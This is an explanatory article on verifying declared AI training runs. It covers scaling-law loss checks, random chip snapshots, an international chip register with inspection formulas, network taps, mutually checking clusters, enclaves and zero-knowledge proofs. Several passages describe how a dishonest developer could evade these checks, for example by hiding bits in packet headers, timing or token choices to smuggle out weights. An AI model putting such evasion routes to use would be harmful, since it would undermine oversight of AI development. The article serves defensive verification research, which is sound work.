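According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters in models with downloadable weights has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models had about 20 times Chinchilla's ratio. A declaration of 500 tokens per parameter is therefore not unusual.

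Longer training also makes the loss less useful for checking a declared token count. If a developer declares 15 trillion tokens for a 70-billion-parameter model but trains on only half of them, the refitted formula predicts a loss just 0.009 higher than for the declared run. At Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, halving the data raises the predicted loss by 0.022.

The last two models in the table are mixture-of-experts designs, and it isn't clear which parameter count to put into a formula fitted to dense models. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The refitted formula predicts a loss of 1.95 with the active parameters and 1.89 with all of them. That difference is seven times the predicted effect of halving the training tokens. A verifier would need a separate scaling law for mixture-of-experts models, and probably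 one for each way of dividing a model into experts.

Better data and algorithms lower the compute needed for the same performance. Dwarkesh's *pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment that combined public model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. In runs of up to 10^19 FLOPs, switching from the oldest data to the newest improved performance as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching from the oldest design to the newest improved it as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Together, the improvements were equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.57 each year.

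These runs were tiny, and the gains may differ at larger scales. Dwarkesh also cites a higher estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues of threefold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64. An accurate reference becomes wrong by a factor of two in compute after about 18 months at 1.57-fold a year, or after less than eight months at threefold.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher", can also make a model perform better than expected from its own training compute. The student learns from the teacher's answers, or from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total, so a declaration can be accurate even when the model is surprisingly good.

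Mertens and colleagues list distillation from teacher models, good data and good engineering as possible reasons why some developers get more out of their compute. They estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently, but they cannot tell from their data how much of the difference is due to distillation.

Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of curve altogether, because a model's loss on ordinary text is no guide to how much of this training it has had. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how the share of problems solved, R, grows with reinforcement-learning compute C. They fitted

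R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. (A and B are unrelated to the constants in the loss formula.) If the success rate starts at 30%, the ceiling is 60% and B is 1, the model solves 45% of problems at C_mid, 54% at four times that compute and 56.7% at eight times, so doubling the compute near the ceiling adds only 2.7 percentage points.

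The ceiling also depends on details of the method. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61%, with no change in the training data. A verifier that didn't know about this change could mistake the improvement for the result of a lot of undeclared training.

These curves can still predict the rest of a run if the method stays the same. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, and the curve closely matched the results up to 100,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that predictions for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the fitted compute, but those for coding and planning were less reliable.

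Commercial budgets have grown faster than that. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of the compute for its initial training, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Applying a curve fitted to one generation of models to the next would require extrapolating well beyond its tested range.

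### A reference curve from the developer's own small runs

Many of these problems become smaller if the verifier compares the declared run with smaller runs by the same developer. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, a scaling law typically requires models that differ only in size and amount of training, with the same architecture and the same kind of data. A developer usually has such runs already, because it needs them to plan the large one. An audit could use them like this:

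1. Before the main run, the developer commits to its data, software and settings, and hands over a series of small runs that use them.
2. The verifier replays some of the small runs from start to finish, then fits the curve by a procedure that both sides agreed in advance.
3. It calculates a range for the loss that the main run should reach with the declared model size and number of tokens.
4. When training ends, it measures the loss of the final checkpoint on text that the developer did not train on. Earlier checkpoints are harder to compare because the learning rate has not yet come down.
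5. If the loss falls outside the range, the verifier asks for an explanation and replays more of the main run.

This screening fits Shavit's call for less exact checks that need less compute and can prompt more demanding ones. Replaying a small run with 1/300 of the compute of a 10^25-FLOP main run takes about 390 H100-days at peak speed, while replaying 300 of the main run's 10,000 segments would take about 3,500.

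The open project Marin registered such a forecast for the largest of its Delphi models, which had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of one of the smaller models, reports that the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, training the largest model on half the tokens would raise its loss by 1.5%, seven times the forecast's error. Misstating the number of tokens by little more than a tenth would change the loss by 0.2%.

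However, one accurate forecast doesn't show how large the error usually is. Marin also predicted a loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the loss was lower than predicted. An audit with a narrow enough tolerance would have flagged the project for this better-than-expected result.

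Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits can give very different predictions in four sets of runs, including the Delphi models. A verifier therefore needs the full range of predictions from good fits. Otherwise, the developer could argue for whichever curve suited its declaration.

Mlodozeniec and Frei calculate that range by dividing the possible values of the constants into boxes. They discard every box that cannot contain a good fit and split the others until they can guarantee an upper and a lower limit for the prediction. Each limit took under a minute to calculate with three constants, but with the five constants of the Chinchilla formula, the calculation exceeded their computing budget at the tolerances they needed. The range also leaves out random variation between runs, since each small run in their data used only one random seed.

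A dishonest developer could influence the comparison in several ways. If it planned to train on twice the declared tokens, it could secretly give the small runs extra data too, so that the curve predicted a lower loss. Replaying the small runs would expose this. The developer could also hand over a slightly damaged copy of the final model and keep the better one, so the verifier has to make sure it is testing the weights the developer uses.

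### What to conclude from a match or a mismatch

If the measured loss matches a curve from replayed small runs, the declared token count is probably about right, provided the developer used the same methods throughout. The narrower the predicted range, the more tightly a match constrains the count. A match with the published Chinchilla formula is much weaker evidence, because an error in the declaration and a difference in methods could cancel out. Neither match can rule out training on forbidden text, which may be just as easy to predict as permitted text, or a second model trained on other chips, which would not affect the first model's loss.

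A loss above the predicted range means the model is worse than it should be given the declared training. Training may have gone badly, or the developer may have changed the data halfway through. The developer may also have declared more training than it did, perhaps to account for chip-hours it spent on something else. An inflated token count can make those hours look legitimate in the compute comparison, so the loss check is most useful here as a second test of that count.

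A loss below the range is harder to interpret. Undeclared training would lower the loss, but so would better data, a better algorithm, a stronger teacher model or test text in the training data. An honest developer that has made a discovery may get the same loss as one that has secretly doubled its compute. The honest developer may also be reluctant to explain its discovery to an auditor.

False alarms would also outnumber real cases if most developers were honest. Suppose 100 of 10,000 declarations are false, and the check flags 80% of the false ones and 10% of the honest ones. It then flags 80 false declarations and 990 honest ones. Penalizing every flagged developer would be indefensible, but a flagged declaration is about seven times as likely to be false as one picked at random, so replaying more of these developers' runs would be a sensible use of a limited budget. An accusation would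 have to rest on a failed replay or on chip records that contradict the declaration.

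## Tying a declared run to the chips that carried it out

A replay gives the same result whichever machines did the original training. Suppose a developer owns 2,000 H100s, trains its declared model on 1,000 of them and reports that the run kept all 2,000 busy. Every segment will pass, even though the other 1,000 chips could have been training something else. Comparing the chip-hours with the declared steps could reveal this, but only if the hours come from a record that the developer can't edit.

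Most of Shavit's 2023 paper is about how to get a record that ties a declared run to the chips that carried it out. In his design, the verifier collects evidence of what a chip had in its memory, and the developer has to produce a transcript that explains it. This requires the chips to store the evidence, the developer to keep transcripts, and someone to track which chips exist and who owns them.

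### Snapshots at random moments

A large model doesn't fit into one chip's memory, so each chip holds only part of the weights, called a shard, which changes with every training step. Shavit wants the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) to interrupt the work at random moments, about once every ten days in his examples. The firmware copies the shard to the owner's storage and computes a hash of it. It then writes the hash to memory on the chip that no other program can change, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

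When the verifier later finds a hash on a chip, the owner must supply the copied shard and a transcript of the run it came from. The shard has to match the hash exactly, but the replay only has to produce a result close to the shard. The verifier also uses the methods described earlier to test whether the transcript is the true one.

The owner needs a transcript for every run, however small, because the verifier can't tell from a shard alone whether it comes from a brief experiment or the middle of a forbidden run. This would require a lot of record-keeping. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 probably went into research and experiments, not final training runs.

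### The chip register and the inspections

An owner could escape the snapshots by using chips that the verifier doesn't know about. To prevent this, Shavit proposes an international register of AI chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips miniaturized enough for efficient AI training. An international body would count the chips at these factories, follow them through cutting and packaging, and record each chip's permanent serial number and owner. If chips disappeared on the way, the last holder would be responsible. Owners would have to report sales and damage.

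Inspectors would then examine a random sample of the registered chips, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number to confirm that the owner hasn't secretly sold it, then collect the hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit insists on physical inspection because people with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its electronic protections, but most such attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide.

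### Deriving the number of inspections

The number of chips to inspect depends on these quantities. (C is now a number of chips, not an amount of compute.)

- H is the size of the run in FLOPs.
- a is the number of FLOPs one chip can do in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the prover owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.
- Tₘ is the number of days between rounds of inspection.
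- s is the number of chips inspected in each round.
- p is the chance of detection that the verifier wants.

The run takes H/a chip-days, so finishing it in T days takes H/(aT) chips. A randomly chosen chip is one of them with probability H/(aTC). It must also have taken a snapshot of the run. Since snapshots come at random, the chance of none in Tₘ days is e^(−fTₘ). The chance that one inspection finds incriminating evidence is therefore

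b = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ))

There are T/Tₘ rounds during the run, with s inspections in each. All of them fail with probability (1 − b)^(sT/Tₘ), which should be no more than 1 − p. Taking logarithms and solving for s gives

s ≥ [ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − b) ] × Tₘ/T

For small b, ln(1 − b) is almost exactly −b, and T cancels out:

inspections per year = 365 s/Tₘ ≈ 365 × ln(1/(1 − p)) × aC / [ H × (1 − e^(−fTₘ)) ]

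The number of inspections therefore depends on the prover's total computing power, aC, and hardly at all on how long the run takes. A prover that uses half as many chips needs twice as long, so each chip goes through twice as many rounds. Shavit calculates that stretching a run up to 100-fold lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, a run on 100 chips for 30 days leaves evidence on about 95 of them, while a run on 3,000 chips for one day leaves evidence on about 285.

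The paper's appendix contains a slip in this derivation, although the paper's final formula is correct. If pₙ is the chance that one round finds nothing, the appendix gives the overall chance of detection as (1 − pₙ)^(T/Tₘ), which is the chance that every round finds something. The correct expression is 1 − pₙ^(T/Tₘ). With pₙ = 0.8 and 12 rounds, the wrong expression gives 4 in a billion and the correct one gives 93%.

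### From Chinchilla to a world inspectorate

Chinchilla's 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs would take one H100 running at peak speed 6,670 days, or about 18 H100s a year. If the prover owns 100,000 H100s, a randomly chosen chip has a 1 in 5,480 chance of being one of the 18. With one snapshot every ten days and monthly inspections, 95% of the chips involved hold a snapshot by the end of the first month, so b, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from the run, is 1 in 5,760. For a 90% chance of detection (p = 0.9), ln(1/(1 − p)) is 2.303, so the verifier needs 2.303 × 5,760, or about 13,300, chip inspections a year.

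The table gives Shavit's figures for runs of different sizes. (Its caption in the paper has T = 30 days, but the numbers only come out with a run of 365 days and inspections every 30.)

| Run | FLOPs | H100s needed to finish in a year | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
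| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10^23 | 19 | 132 | 13,300 | 1,330,000 |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.56 × 10^24 | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected, 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected, 1 trillion parameters | 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| Projected, 10 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10^28 | 412,000 | – | – | 58 |

A dash means that the owner has too few chips to finish the run in a year. The last three rows use only the compute budgets from the Chinchilla study's projections, so they depend little on whether the projected split between model size and data is the best one. The 280-billion-parameter run is just below the EU threshold. Catching it among 100,000 chips takes about 770 inspections a year, a seventeenth as many as for Chinchilla, because a bigger run leaves traces on more chips.

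H counts only the computing done after a run passes the legal limit, because a snapshot from before that point could also have come from a run that stopped before reaching the limit. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice the limit.

The number of inspections also depends on the other settings. Raising the chance of detection from 90% to 99% doubles it. Taking snapshots every 100 days instead of every ten multiplies it by 3.7, while taking them daily reduces it by only 5%. The formula also assumes that every chip runs at peak speed, which makes the run seem smaller and harder to find than it would be. At a more realistic utilization of 40%, Chinchilla would need 2.5 times as many chip-days, and about 5,300 inspections would be enough.

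Several owners could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, especially if their government told them to. An international verifier would then have to treat all the world's chips as one stock. For this case, Shavit assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and the projected 280-billion-parameter run. The formula gives 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

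### The same calculation with current chips

The world's computing power has grown since 2023, but at the end of 2025 it was still below the amount Shavit allowed for. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that AI chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were operating at that time, out of about 20 million sold. Shavit's hypothetical stock was equivalent to 30 million H100s.

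Suppose all of this computing power came from Google's TPUv7, a current chip. It can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so the stock would be about 7 million chips. Finding the 280-billion-parameter run among them would take

365 × 2.303 × (16 × 10^6) × (8.64 × 10^19) / [ (9.9 × 10^24) × 0.95 ] ≈ 124,000

inspections a year, or work for 124 inspectors. Each would still check 1,000 chips, and together they would check about 2% of the stock. If the developer trained in 8-bit arithmetic, its chips would work about twice as fast and the number would double to 247,000. For a run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, about 12,000 inspections would be enough.

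Checking one developer takes far fewer inspections. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025, which would mean about 13,500 inspections a year for the same 280-billion-parameter run. But OpenAI owns very little of this hardware and rents most of it from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. The register would list those companies as the owners, and they would have to get the transcripts from their customers.

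### Old chips, firmware and other work

These encouraging staffing figures apply only to chips with working snapshot firmware. Many older chips lack the security hardware that the firmware needs, and governments may be unable to locate them. Chips last for several years, so replacing them would take time. Even a small number could matter, since a thousand unregistered H100s at 40% utilization could do 1.3 × 10^25 FLOPs in a year.

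The verifier also has to trust the firmware. Chips would need to reject any version that the chipmaker hadn't signed, as well as older versions without snapshots. They would also have to prove remotely when they received an update, since an owner could otherwise install the right firmware just before an inspection. These measures don't help if the chipmaker has built in a way to switch the snapshots off. A government checking a rival that makes its own chips would have good reason to worry about this. Shavit suggests publishing the design of the chip's security components so that anyone can examine it, but he considers supply-chain attacks a wider problem that his paper can't solve.

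AI chips do other work too, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no simple way for the firmware to recognize AI training. Until someone finds one, owners would have to exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the rest. Even small exemptions would be risky, because one percent of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025, gathered in one cluster, could perform 10^25 FLOPs in 17 hours at peak speed.

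The snapshots could also slow honest training. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, a run on 10,000 chips would stop 1,000 times a day, or every 86 seconds, if the whole run had to wait for each one. If each pause lasted one second, the run would lose 1.2% of its time. A run on 100,000 chips would lose 12%, far above Shavit's 1% yardstick. Taking snapshots less often would reduce the delay, but inspectors would then have to visit more chips.

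### Recording the traffic instead

Several designs from 2026 leave the chips as they are and record the traffic on the cables with network taps, devices that copy the traffic without disturbing it. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the German stock exchange already has dozens of them for recording trading traffic.

The most complete plan is a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. It argues that totals such as training FLOPs are too coarse to expose secret AI development, and asks for evidence that can identify every single pass through a model. The retrofit should take weeks or months, not years, and ideally cost less than 1% as much as the hardware it monitors. In outline, it works like this:

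1. All traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside world passes through a tap, which hashes it in batches.
2. The tap sends the hashes to the verifier, and the prover keeps the traffic itself. Both sides note when each hash arrives.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover has to supply the traffic behind them to a secure facility. (How such a facility could protect the prover's secrets is the subject of the next section.)
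4. The facility checks that the traffic matches the hashes, reruns the computation that supposedly produced it and compares the results.

The prover commits to all its traffic before it knows what the verifier will pick, so the sampling formula for replays applies here too.

The taps make it hard to get the results of secret computing out of the building, but they don't prevent the computing itself. They also avoid some of the problems with snapshots, because they work with chips of any age, need no help from the chipmaker, and don't require anyone to distinguish AI from other work before recording it. However, the prover would also have to be able to explain traffic from non-AI work, such as a climate model.

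*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) describes a related design that quantifies how much information could still leak. The verifier picks an output at random and measures how well a permitted computation predicts it from the recorded inputs. The better the prediction, the less hidden information the output can carry.

### What the fingerprinting paper built

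Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed description of such a tap in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They designed it so that neither side has to trust the other's chips, because no known test can reliably rule out sabotage by a capable government.

They rely instead on optical splitters, simple glass parts that send the same light down two fibres. The verifier's device computes the hashes, and a splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the device sends. The prover computes the same hashes from its own data, so it can tell whether the device is sending anything else.

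The device also has to remove places where the prover could hide messages. The sender can freely choose some fields in each packet's header, and one of these, the port number, could carry about 15 secret bits per connection. The device overwrites such fields with random numbers. So that neither side controls these numbers, each side commits to a value, both reveal their values, and the device combines them. The device also sends packets on a fixed schedule so that the prover can't signal through their timing.

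Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation in Python and built no hardware. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, over 2,500 times as much. Other groups have built devices that clean packet headers at that speed, but only for situations where one party trusts the device. The rest of the paper consists of estimates, and the whole arrangement still needs testing in practice.

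The storage should be affordable. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs that only answers users would send out at most 40 gigabytes per second. The prover would have to store 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The verifier would need up to 200 petabytes if it kept a hash for every packet, or 2 petabytes with one hash per 100 packets. Hashing packets in larger batches also protects users' privacy, since a one-token packet could be as easy to guess from its hash as a learning rate.

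The estimates of what could still leak out are less reassuring. The table converts them into the time needed to smuggle out a secretly trained one-terabyte model. The first and last rows are for 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity, and the second is for one 100-gigabit link.

| Hiding place | Estimated capacity | Time for one terabyte | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of words in the AI's answers | 40 million bits per second | About 2 days | Exact replay |
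| Number of packets sent every 10 milliseconds | About 1,900 bits per second | About 130 years | A fixed number per connection |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits per day | About 20 million years | Watching the failure rate |

The first row comes from the tolerance for rounding differences, which lets the prover hide about 0.1 bits in each token through its choice of tokens. The tap therefore depends heavily on the reproducible arithmetic described earlier.

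A prover may not need to get a whole model out, though. A few bits are enough to reveal whether a new training method works better than the old one, and Cankaya and colleagues concede that no tap can stop leaks that small. They also don't restrict hidden messages going in. Guards and sensors would have to rule out every other route, including radio signals and fluctuations on the power lines.

### Taps for training runs

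Taps at the edge of a data centre are best suited to monitoring models that answer users, because every question and answer crosses the boundary. Most of the traffic in a training run stays inside, since chips can exchange gradients, read data from storage and save checkpoints without sending anything out of the building. Tying a declared training run to particular chips therefore also requires taps on the internal networks. Cankaya estimates what these would cost.

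| Position of the taps | What they record | Share of the data centre's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | Instructions, questions and answers, models leaving | Less than 0.01% |
| Storage network | Training data being read, checkpoints being saved | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between AI chips | A random sample of gradients and other intermediate results | 0.2–1.5% |

Storage taps could serve much the same purpose as Shavit's snapshots by recording a hash of each checkpoint, and the time, as the cluster saved it. If the prover later presented an invented transcript, the taps would have no matching hashes from the right dates. A sample of gradients would also identify a particular training step on a particular link.

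The gradients are harder to handle because there are far too many to store. To answer a challenge, the prover would have to recompute them bit for bit. Alternatively, the tap could keep the few gradients it sampled, and the verifier could compare them with an approximate replay.

Optical splitters also can't copy traffic on the copper cables that often connect chips in the same rack. Tapping copper would take the manufacturers' help and at least a year of preparation. Google links more than 9,000 of its chips into a single group, so a developer could complete a leading training run without sending anything through the taps between groups. The verifier would then have to rely on the storage and edge taps.

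In the online discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, one reader objected that requiring exact replay for every training run would slow down honest developers and drive serious work to unmonitored hardware. Cankaya replied that software for running finished models is usually repeatable already, but that verifying training is a very different problem. He suggested starting with finished models in use and relying on audits of new models until methods for verifying training are ready.

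## Checking a run without exposing its secrets

To replay even one segment, a verifier needs the model's weights at the start of that segment, the training text and the code. Replaying fewer segments takes less computing but doesn't protect the model, because one checkpoint from late in the run contains the results of nearly all the training the developer paid for. If the developer does the rerun on its own machines, the verifier has to trust the developer's report of the result.

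There are three ways to check a run without exposing its secrets. The two sides can rerun the segments on isolated machines that release only the result of the check. They can use an enclave, a sealed-off part of a chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Or the developer can rerun the segments itself and add a zero-knowledge proof, a file that shows the result is correct but reveals nothing else. The table compares these methods and includes two versions of the isolated machines.

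| Method | Whom each side must trust | What gets out | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared cluster | The makers of its chips | A yes or no for each check | The replays and a guarded site | Proposal |
| Separate clusters that check one another | Its own machines, and simple parts that both sides can inspect | An agreed answer, and one bit for each deliberate fault | Target: under 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1% | Working draft |
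| Enclave | The chipmaker and its handling of secret keys | The program's output, or everything after a successful physical attack | Chips with this feature | On sale, but unsuited to the largest models |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the checking software, plus network taps for training | The answer, and at least the model's rough size | Running a model: 70 to 95 times the usual GPU time. Training: an estimated 2–10%, plus the proofs | Prototype for finished models, design for training |

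### A cluster that both sides trust

Shavit's solution is a cluster that the prover trusts to keep its files secret and the verifier trusts to run the checks correctly. In outline, the procedure is:

1. The prover gives the verifier a hash of its training transcript. If the audit began with a snapshot from a chip, the verifier already has the hash of that snapshot.
2. The verifier chooses the segments to replay and the tests to run.
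3. The prover copies the original files to the cluster, which hashes them and compares the results with the commitments.
4. The cluster replays the segments, tests whether the transcript is the true one and checks whether the run complied with the rule.
5. The cluster reports whether the run passed. The verifier never receives the files.

The cluster can be fairly small. In the earlier example of a run at the EU threshold, replaying 300 of 10,000 segments took about 3,500 chip-days, so 100 H100s could do it in five weeks at peak speed.

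A single yes-or-no answer reveals little, but twenty can single out one of a million possibilities, so a verifier that could run any test it liked could work out a secret setting. The prover would therefore want to inspect each test beforehand. This doesn't weaken the current audit if the prover has already committed to its transcript, but a test the prover has seen will be less useful in later audits.

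Both sides can guard the building and inspect the cables. The chips are harder to check, because one side or its allies will probably have made them.

### Separate machines that check one another

Cankaya's working paper, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, advises researchers to spend much less effort on AI chips that two rival states could both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The change adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics for nuclear treaties and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

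In Cankaya's design, the prover, the verifier and a third party each supply a small cluster that they trust themselves. The clusters stand in the prover's data centre, cut off from outside networks, and might fill only three server racks. They use different hardware and software so that one weakness can't affect them all. Optical splitters like those in the network taps connect them, and both sides can inspect these under a microscope. An audit would go like this:

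1. The verifier sends in the hashes it wants to check over a one-way link. Its end has a laser but no receiver, and the other end has a receiver but no laser.
2. The prover supplies the data behind those hashes, and the splitters give every cluster the same copy.
3. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation and applies the agreed rule.
4. The clusters compare answers, and nothing leaves unless they agree.
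5. The prover's equipment converts the answer from light to electricity and back, which removes any message hidden in the light signal. A splitter returns a copy to the verifier's cluster, which checks that the answer hasn't changed.

The verifier can rely on the answer because its own cluster computed it. The prover doesn't have to trust that cluster, because the cluster can send out only an answer that the prover's cluster also computed. If the check finds no problems, the answer may consist only of the hashes the verifier asked about.

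Simple processors are easier to secure than AI chips but far too slow to rerun a large model, so each side can use both. The simple processor sends the AI chip the inputs but not the result that the prover declared, then compares the chip's output with that result. A sabotaged AI chip can't copy a result it never received, so it can pass only by doing the computation.

Some information can still escape through faults. The verifier's cluster could deliberately give a wrong answer whenever a certain secret bit is 1, and the missing report would reveal that bit. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating. The limit would have to be low, because these clusters work directly on weights and training data, and even a few leaked bits could matter.

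Honest clusters must also produce results that are identical to the last bit, so the design depends on reproducible arithmetic. Even then, a mismatch may be hard to interpret. A prover that can't produce data matching a hash has clearly failed. But if the data match and the repeated computation gives a different result, the prover may have misreported its software, or a machine may have malfunctioned. Cankaya leaves open how to settle such cases. One commenter on the draft warned that a cheater could keep its violations small enough to pass for false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore them.

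Arms control researchers have built simpler systems on the same principle, such as CIVET, which analyses radiation data from a nuclear warhead and gives inspectors only a yes or no. The AI version exists only as a draft, and basic questions remain about how to install the clusters securely, how to power them without creating a new way for information to leak, and whether every data centre needs its own set.

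### Secure enclaves

An enclave needs only one machine, and a process called attestation can prove what that machine is running. As the machine starts up, it hashes each piece of software before running it. The chip signs the hashes with a secret key from its manufacturer. A remote user can check the signature, compare the hashes with those of the agreed program, and only then release the key that decrypts the data.

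Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents a scheme of this kind, developed with the company Pattern Labs, to protect model weights and users' data. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the server gets the keys only if the measurements from every stage of its start-up match the expected values.

In an audit, the prover could encrypt a checkpoint and its training data so that only an enclave running the agreed replay program could read them. Attestation would show that this program was running unaltered on a genuine chip, but not that it was free of mistakes or that the prover had supplied the true transcript. The verifier would therefore still need all the other tests.

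The safety organisation FAR.AI describes the weaknesses of enclaves in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), its account of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers. Users have to trust the company that designed and made the chip, including its handling of the keys. Enclaves also give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. According to noze, Nvidia explicitly excludes such attacks from those its H100 is meant to withstand. This is a serious problem in an audit, because whoever houses the machine could attack it. A prover that extracted the signing key could forge the attestation, and a verifier that broke the protection would get the weights.

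Rival states have a further reason to refuse, because only a few companies make these chips and each is subject to some government. Cankaya thinks states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone their own. New chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026).

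A domestic regulator that already trusts the chipmaker might find an enclave good enough. But *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current enclaves as unsuitable for large-scale training and for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. AFTUNE gets around the enclave's memory limit by dividing the run into blocks, though its developers tested it only on fine-tuning.

### How a proof can hide what it is about

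Suppose Alice wants to convince Bob, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Bob puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Alice tells him whether he swapped them, and they repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Bob is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know what colour either ball is.

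Zero-knowledge proofs about computations also rely on questions that the prover can't predict. The prover writes the computation as a long list of small equations, such as "this number is the product of those two", which all hold only if every operation was correct. It encodes the numbers in a way that spreads any error widely, commits to them, and then answers random questions about them. Because of the encoding, a modest number of questions will almost certainly reveal even one wrong operation. Sampled replay has no such encoding, so it can miss a single false segment. The questions can come from a hash of the commitment, which the prover can't control, so the whole exchange fits into one file that anyone can check.

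In symbols, the prover shows that it knows a secret w for which

C(x, w) = y

For a language model, C is the forward pass, x the question, y the answer and w the weights. The prover also publishes a commitment to w, so it can't switch to other weights later. Standard systems hide the weights but reveal the model's design, such as its number of layers, because C is public.

### FlashProve: proving which model answered

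In *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), Anthropic and its academic partners presented FlashProve, a prototype that lets users check whether an answer came from the model the provider named. The provider first commits to the model's weights. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), this takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. The provider then generates a separate proof for each request.

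Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active. On a single H100, FlashProve proved about 110 tokens per second, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. One earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. The FlashProve proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was 19 MB, and an ordinary processor could check it in about 17 seconds without the weights.

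Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, attributes the speed to three design choices. The amount of work depends only on the active parameters, the GPU loads the weights a piece at a time, and the system proves many requests together after the model has answered them. When the system proves one request at a time instead of 24, the speed drops to 17 tokens per second.

Proving an answer still took about 72 times as much GPU time as producing it normally, and about 94 times as much when the ordinary system was running at its busiest. No company would accept that overhead for every answer, but an audit needs only a random sample. Proving one request in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the provider's computing. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than about one request in 1,000 came from the wrong model, however many requests there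 were in total. One H100 could generate the 3,000 proofs in about eight hours.

FlashProve is not ready for everyday use. It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, which is too few for many real tasks. Anthropic proved the protocol's main guarantees in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

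An auditor could use such proofs to check that a company sells access to the model it declared, but the proofs contain no information about how the company trained it.

### Why training is harder to prove

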